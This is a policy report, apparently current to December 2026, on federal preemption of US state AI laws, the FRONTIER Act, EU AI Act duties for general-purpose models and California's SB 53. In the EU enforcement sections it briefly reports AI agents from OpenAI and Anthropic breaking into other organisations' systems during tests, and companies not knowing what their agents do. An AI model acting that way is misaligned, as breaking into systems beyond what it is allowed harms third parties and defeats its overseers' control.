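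A broken promise could have legal consequences under American consumer protection law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company that advertises safety tests it has not done could face a lawsuit. In August 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken such laws, but their letter concerned an attack by its AI agents on another company, not a testing agreement. Even a successful case over a false promise would punish the deception, and a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

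## The defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have since tried several more times to override state AI laws. As of 4 December 2026 none of these attempts has succeeded, though Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

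### What the ban would have blocked

The moratorium was a clause in H.R. 1, the budget bill that President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". It would have barred state and local governments, for ten years and with some exceptions, from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, 2025).

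States could still have passed AI laws under the moratorium, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that they were unlikely to do so if they could not enforce them. Her long list of existing laws at risk included Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, California's rules on disclosing training data and Tennessee's protection for artists' voices.

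No state had yet enacted a law on frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came later in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three regulate the developers of AI models, so the House text would have made them unenforceable until 2035, and the states might not have passed them.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, whereas most bills need 60 of 100 votes. Provisions in a reconciliation bill must mainly concern federal spending or revenue, and the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, advises on whether they do. A plain ban on state laws might well have failed that test. Even Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator who argued for a single federal rule, was unsure that the House version could get through, according to Fortune (2025).

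Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. His first version applied to a $42 billion broadband fund, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a later version covered only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, though Cantwell maintained that the wording still put the $42 billion at risk. The parliamentarian allowed a narrower version on 27 June.

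The condition made the Senate's ban weaker than the House's, because a state could refuse the money and go on enforcing its laws. If only the smaller fund was at stake, a state as rich as California might well have given up its share to keep SB 53. A poorer state counting on the broadband money would have had a harder choice if Cantwell was right.

### How a close fight ended 99 to 1

Cruz still had to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who wanted to protect musicians and children. On 29 June they announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and images. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected that phrase to cause a lot of litigation and thought the exemptions would probably not protect the laws Blackburn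 cared about. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* predicted the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exemption for generally applicable laws to keep regulating AI.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI-generated likenesses while the states had acted. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the ban. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Cruz voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

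The fight was closer than the 99 votes to remove the ban suggest. Republicans held 53 seats, but Andrews counts four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the ban from the start, Blackburn among them. With the 47 members on the Democratic side, that made 51 votes, just enough to remove it. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and no one else had changed sides, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Once she abandoned the deal, the remaining supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote for an unpopular ban that was about to lose. The 99 votes are therefore poor evidence that nearly every senator objected to federal preemption of state AI laws.

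Opposition outside the Senate was broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. The House had passed the bill by one vote and would have had to approve the Senate's changes, but Marjorie Taylor Greene and other members refused to support a final bill containing the moratorium. Large technology companies supported the moratorium. According to Cruz, President Trump did too, and had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

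Many of these opponents were defending child safety, consumer protection, musicians' rights or the powers of the states. Far fewer seem to have been concerned about catastrophic risk. A ban that covered only frontier AI laws could therefore face a smaller opposing coalition.

The vote itself compels nothing. This report includes it only because the later frontier AI laws depended on it, so its value depends on the value of those laws. Brundage thinks the state laws of 2025 have fatal flaws. If he is right, the states have so far made poor use of their freedom to regulate AI, though the stronger state laws he wants would need the same freedom. The vote also gave the states no lasting protection, since Congress can preempt their laws whenever it has the votes.

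### Later attempts and their legal effect

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time by seeking to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after paying for broadband networks. Every state AI law stayed in force after the order, which depends for its effect on winning in court or making states afraid to lose money. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends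 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described a court ruling from the task force's work as a future possibility.

The administration had more success opposing a state bill directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed HB 286, which would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have at least 500 million dollars in revenue to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

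In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The request did not change anyone's legal duties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a federal law can displace a conflicting state law even if Congress did not expressly say so. The FTC would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would mostly inform companies and judges of the agency's view, and the courts would decide whether a conflict exists. The statement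 remains a proposal and has had no legal effect.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado had already decided to replace the act by the time the FTC used it as an example. The 2024 version would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for instance in hiring or lending. A company that followed certain listed steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. These duties were to begin in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to the end of June.

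Before they could begin, xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal government thus got much of what it wanted without showing that federal law displaced the act or that the act was otherwise unlawful.

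How much the lawsuits contributed is uncertain. Polis had voiced reservations about the original act when he signed it, and businesses had lobbied against it ever since, so he might have agreed to weaken it anyway. The case does show that a state legislature can be persuaded to weaken its own strong law even though Congress has never preempted it.

Colorado's act was probably more vulnerable than the frontier laws because it would have applied to ordinary employers and lenders as well as to AI developers, so many more companies had a reason to fight it. Some states have resisted pressure. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 after a technology trade association asked him to veto it.

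### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years.

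The Business Software Alliance and another industry group supported the draft. Labour unions, consumer groups and 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The one on catastrophic risk, H.R. 9925, is the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Its duties increase with a developer's size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

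| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
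| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety measures continuously |

Breaches of these duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Most of the bill only requires developers to disclose information and submit to checks, but it would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the secretary found that the danger remained. A person who wilfully broke such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

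In exchange, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. These exceptions cover much of what the opponents of the 2025 ban were defending. The new clause also covers narrower subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

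The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors clearly meant to displace them. But a state could argue in court that its existing duties are not new. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks, whereas section 9 has no delayed start. State duties could therefore lapse months before the federal ones replaced them.

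### One national standard or many state laws

The industry's main objection is the cost of complying with different state laws. AI companies sell the same product in every state, so if states define AI differently or demand different safeguards, a company must either comply with every state's rules or leave some markets. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of both Obernolte-Trahan texts, has argued that 50 different sets of rules could make America fall behind China. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, says the burden is heaviest for small businesses.

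The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, and hardly any is money saved on complying with state laws. The estimate is only as reliable as the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

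The CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is a lot for a company to follow, but few of them concern frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers the area where the patchwork of state rules is smallest, with three closely related laws that bind a few very rich developers. The small businesses Schruers worries about do not spend enough on computing to train a model with 10^26 operations. His examples of conflicting rules, from a debate on 1 December 2026, are laws that make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Section 9 would do little to resolve those conflicts, because it leaves states free to protect minors.

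State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not, and that a state can try out a rule and correct it before the whole country adopts it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia objected at the same debate to a three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI". But he conceded that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state borders. Such risks are a strong argument for a federal frontier law, since a dangerous model would not stay in the state that failed to regulate it, but a weaker argument for preventing California from requiring more.

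### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On 19 November Trahan proposed settling the dispute with floor preemption, under which the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Companies would lose much of the uniformity they want, because any state could still go further. It would also be hard to tell which state laws are stricter. A state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but impose smaller fines, and a court would then have to decide whether the state law was stricter overall.

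Trahan has released only a summary of the new version. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that it would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a December floor vote on a package combining several of the bills. The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law first.

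Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they can block a repeat of the 2025 ban, even in a budget bill. Passing their own law will be harder, because a bill with floor preemption would normally need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, on the current House count, 31 Republican representatives to override him. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, EPIC's director, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers thought Congress would do something but doubted that the result would be comprehensive.

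## The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has bound developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. As of 4 December 2026, the Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 companies and is reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not fined anyone under these rules.

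Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers general-purpose models. Every provider of these models has to document them. Providers of the most capable models also have to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

### Which companies the rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. This includes the model behind a chatbot but not one that only plays chess. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the company is based, though one outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it.

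According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can put a model on the market without selling it, either by giving it away in the course of business or by building it into its own product. Models used only for minor internal purposes are exempt unless they carry systemic risk, so a company may have obligations for a very capable model that only its own staff use.

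### Duties of every provider

Article 53 gives every provider four duties:

- **Technical documentation:** keep a record of how the company trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.
- **Information for other developers:** tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do.
- **Copyright:** have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for owners who have opted out of data mining.
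- **Training data:** publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, as a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. These duties don't limit what a model may do, and the last two are mainly about copyright.

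### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission can amend these criteria as the technology develops, so the EU can raise the threshold without passing a new law.

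Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission decides.

Article 55 then adds four duties:

1. **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests.
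2. **Risk mitigation.** It assesses and reduces systemic risks that may arise from developing, releasing or using the model.
3. **Incident reporting.** It records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.
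4. **Cybersecurity.** It protects the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

The second duty matters most for the dispute over whether AI laws constrain anyone. Brundage complained that a company could satisfy California's law by publishing a poor policy. By contrast, a provider that told the Commission about a serious risk but did nothing to reduce it would still break Article 55. But the Act does not require providers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

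### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how quickly a company must report an incident. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in such details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. (A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content.)

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that follows it goes through these steps:

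1. **Write a safety framework.** The company sets out how it will assess and manage risks. It completes the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The company also looks for others specific to the model.
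3. **Analyse each risk.** It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Independent outside evaluators take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find qualified people.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares its findings with risk levels it defined in advance, allowing a safety margin. If a risk is too high, it does not go ahead with developing or releasing the model until it has reduced the risk.
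5. **Apply safeguards.** These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, releasing it in stages, and protecting the weights from outsiders and from the company's own staff.
6. **Report on the model.** The AI Office normally receives a report by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months.
7. **Monitor the model and report incidents.** The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

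Each company chooses the risk levels in the fourth step itself, as under the Seoul commitments, so a company that sets them too high could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code comes with a regulator, the AI Office, which sees the framework and the test results. If the AI Office thinks the levels are too high, it can say that the company has not met its duty under Article 55. The public sees much less, since companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce the risks.

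### Who signed the code

Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Those that don't sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. The Commission indicated that it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that in the first year it would be lenient with those that had not yet fully implemented it. Under Article 101, it takes commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

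The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirm that codes of practice create no presumption of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a company that signed one had broken the Act.

The leading companies had chosen their positions by August 2025:

| Position in August 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
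| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies still have to meet the Act's duties for any models they offer in the EU.

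### The calendar and the Omnibus

The rules for general-purpose models arrived in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet for these models |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models newly placed on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

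For a year, therefore, the duties were law but the Commission could not punish companies for breaching them. The last date gives older models a long exemption, and developers may well retire many of them before it ends. GPT-5 does not qualify because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators hurried it through to move deadlines due on 2 August. The Omnibus gave companies until 2 December 2027 to comply with the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. Where a high-risk system is part of a regulated product, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not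 ready.

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models almost untouched. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, or Articles 88 to 94, which contain most of the Commission's powers over models. Its one change to the chapter on these models, in Article 56(6), removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The recitals contain no mention of a change to the fines for model providers or to the August 2027 deadline. These rules therefore count as in force, while the high-risk rules are enacted but not yet in force.

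The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in some ways. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income for each day that a company fails to obey certain orders. These new powers cover AI systems, and the office has separate powers to enforce the rules on the underlying models. Most of the leading developers sell a product built on their own model, so the office can often use either set of powers against the same company.

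### The fine and the Commission's other powers

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum is 600 million euros, since that is more than 15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros, so the maximum for any company with a lower turnover is the fixed sum of 15 million euros.

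A fine could be far lower than the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It can fine only providers that acted intentionally or negligently. The higher maximum that news reports sometimes give, 35 million euros or 7 per cent, applies to the practices the Act bans outright.

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on model providers. It acts through the AI Office, and it has four main powers besides fines:

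- **Requests for information (Article 91).** It can demand the company's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can tell a provider to comply with the Act or, after an evaluation has raised serious concerns, to reduce a risk.
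- **Market restrictions (Article 93).** It can tell a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that refuses any of these faces a fine under Article 101. The power to evaluate goes much further than the American testing agreements, because the developer cannot lawfully turn the testers away. Withdrawal from the market could cost a company more than the fine if it earns much of its revenue in Europe. The Commission has not used either power on a general-purpose model so far.

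### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The 24 August date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers before the office and 29 August falls on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests on LinkedIn.

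One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. According to Mondaq, another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Under the Omnibus, a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system but can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 101, which covers models, does not treat simple requests separately and allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

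The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

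The Commission may open formal proceedings next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who expect this to happen in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some reports in October overstated how far the Commission had gone by calling the requests an investigation.

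This is fairly quick for a regulator that has had enforcement powers for four months. Requesting information takes the Commission little effort, whereas it would have to defend a fine against a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

### Whether providers have changed their conduct

The best published evidence concerns incident reporting. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). That is roughly what Article 55 and the code are meant to achieve. But the companies might have briefed a major government anyway, and they told the public soon afterwards. Virkkunen later admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing, which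 a reporting deadline cannot fix.

xAI published the final version of its overdue Seoul framework in the month the duties began, shortly after signing the safety chapter. That timing is also consistent with the EU rules having prompted publication, though they may have been only one reason.

The training-data summaries suggest the opposite, since more than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty took effect. Some may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models. Others may have waited until the Commission could fine them, in which case it will become clearer over the next year whether the requests made them comply.

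There is no well-documented case of a company delaying a release, withdrawing a model or changing its training because of Article 55. By Derja's test, the rules have shown few results so far. But the Commission keeps the reports it receives confidential, so the lack of documented cases is not strong evidence that the rules have had no effect.

### Objections to the EU rules

Critics object that the duties are vague. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and tests that reflect the "state of the art", and a company can be fined for misjudging either. The code clarifies much of this for its signatories by naming risks and setting deadlines in days, but it gives less guidance to a company that refused to sign. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them. Article 55 requires testing but does not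 mention outside experts, who are mentioned in the code. If the Commission treats such provisions of the code as legal requirements, companies will have to follow them whether or not they signed, and Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act will have some merit.

Some vagueness is useful, though. A developer cannot design a model to fall just below a duty to reduce systemic risks, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the chip limits, and the duty can cover dangers that nobody had listed in 2024. The Act's vagueness about whether it covers models still in testing is harder to defend. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it does not, and that question could decide the first case the Commission brings.

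Another worry is that the AI Office has too few people to supervise some of the richest companies in the world. The Omnibus also gave it many more AI systems to supervise. EU legislators seem to share the worry, since the same law requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the requirement is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

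The office can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. Until these work, it will depend heavily on what the companies tell it, which is a serious limitation because it has already learned of incidents from newspapers.

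Brundage feared that American pressure would weaken enforcement. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a case against OpenAI and Anthropic would give him another example. So far the pressure has not visibly stopped the Commission. The Omnibus left the model rules in place, the Commission sent its requests within a month, and in July 2026 it fined Google 890 million euros under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. By mid-September Google had changed its search results to stop favouring its other services. The Commission is evidently still willing to fine an American company, but it has yet to show that willingness under the AI Act. A long delay in opening the expected proceedings would make Brundage's fear more plausible.

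European companies have complained as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models by two years. They worried that complex rules would make Europe less competitive with America and China. The Omnibus later delayed the high-risk rules by most of the two years they wanted, but did not delay the rules on general-purpose models. Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025, which suggests it found the rules inconvenient but manageable.

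The complaint about competition is fairly weak when applied to the model rules. A developer from California or Shanghai has the same duties as Mistral when it offers a model in the EU, and few European companies train models large enough for the heavier tier. European businesses that build on other companies' models also benefit from the information that Article 53 requires providers to share. The criticism of the fines is stronger. A provider with a turnover of 50 million euros could in theory have to pay 15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover, while the maximum for a large company is 3 per cent. For breaches of other parts of the Act, Article 99 caps a small company's fine at either a fixed amount or a share of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, has no such protection, so a small provider has to rely on the Commission to keep the fine proportionate.

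## California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires less of developers than the EU's AI Act. A large developer has to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain incidents, but it does not have to reduce any risk to a level the state finds acceptable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its duties began on 1 January 2026 and were still in force on 4 December 2026.

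### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to give the attorney general their safety plans and to be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's final text also required a yearly outside audit and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack.

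The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the centre of the industry. Newsom was also proud of that position, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) points out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state.

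Newsom's main stated objection was to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

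Newsom's stated objection does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute and ignores where a company uses them. The bills differ mainly in how much they require, so the burden on developers probably mattered more to him than which models the bills covered.

### The expert group and what SB 53 kept

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders have ways to check those disclosures, including independent evaluation,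 whistleblower protections and incident reporting. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarises the approach to disclosure as "trust but verify".

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out these recommendations. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. The two texts compare as follows:

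| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted version and send a copy to the attorney general | Kept: publish on the company's website |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Dropped |
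| Liability when a breach leads to harm | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year | Dropped: the company only describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Kept, but usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Kept for employees who work on the relevant risks |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who could train a covered model | Dropped |
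| New oversight board | Yes | Dropped: existing agencies do the work |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Kept, if the state funds it |

SB 53 left out every provision that could have stopped a release or made a developer liable for damage. It also left out the yearly audit, the most direct way to verify companies' claims.

### Who has to comply

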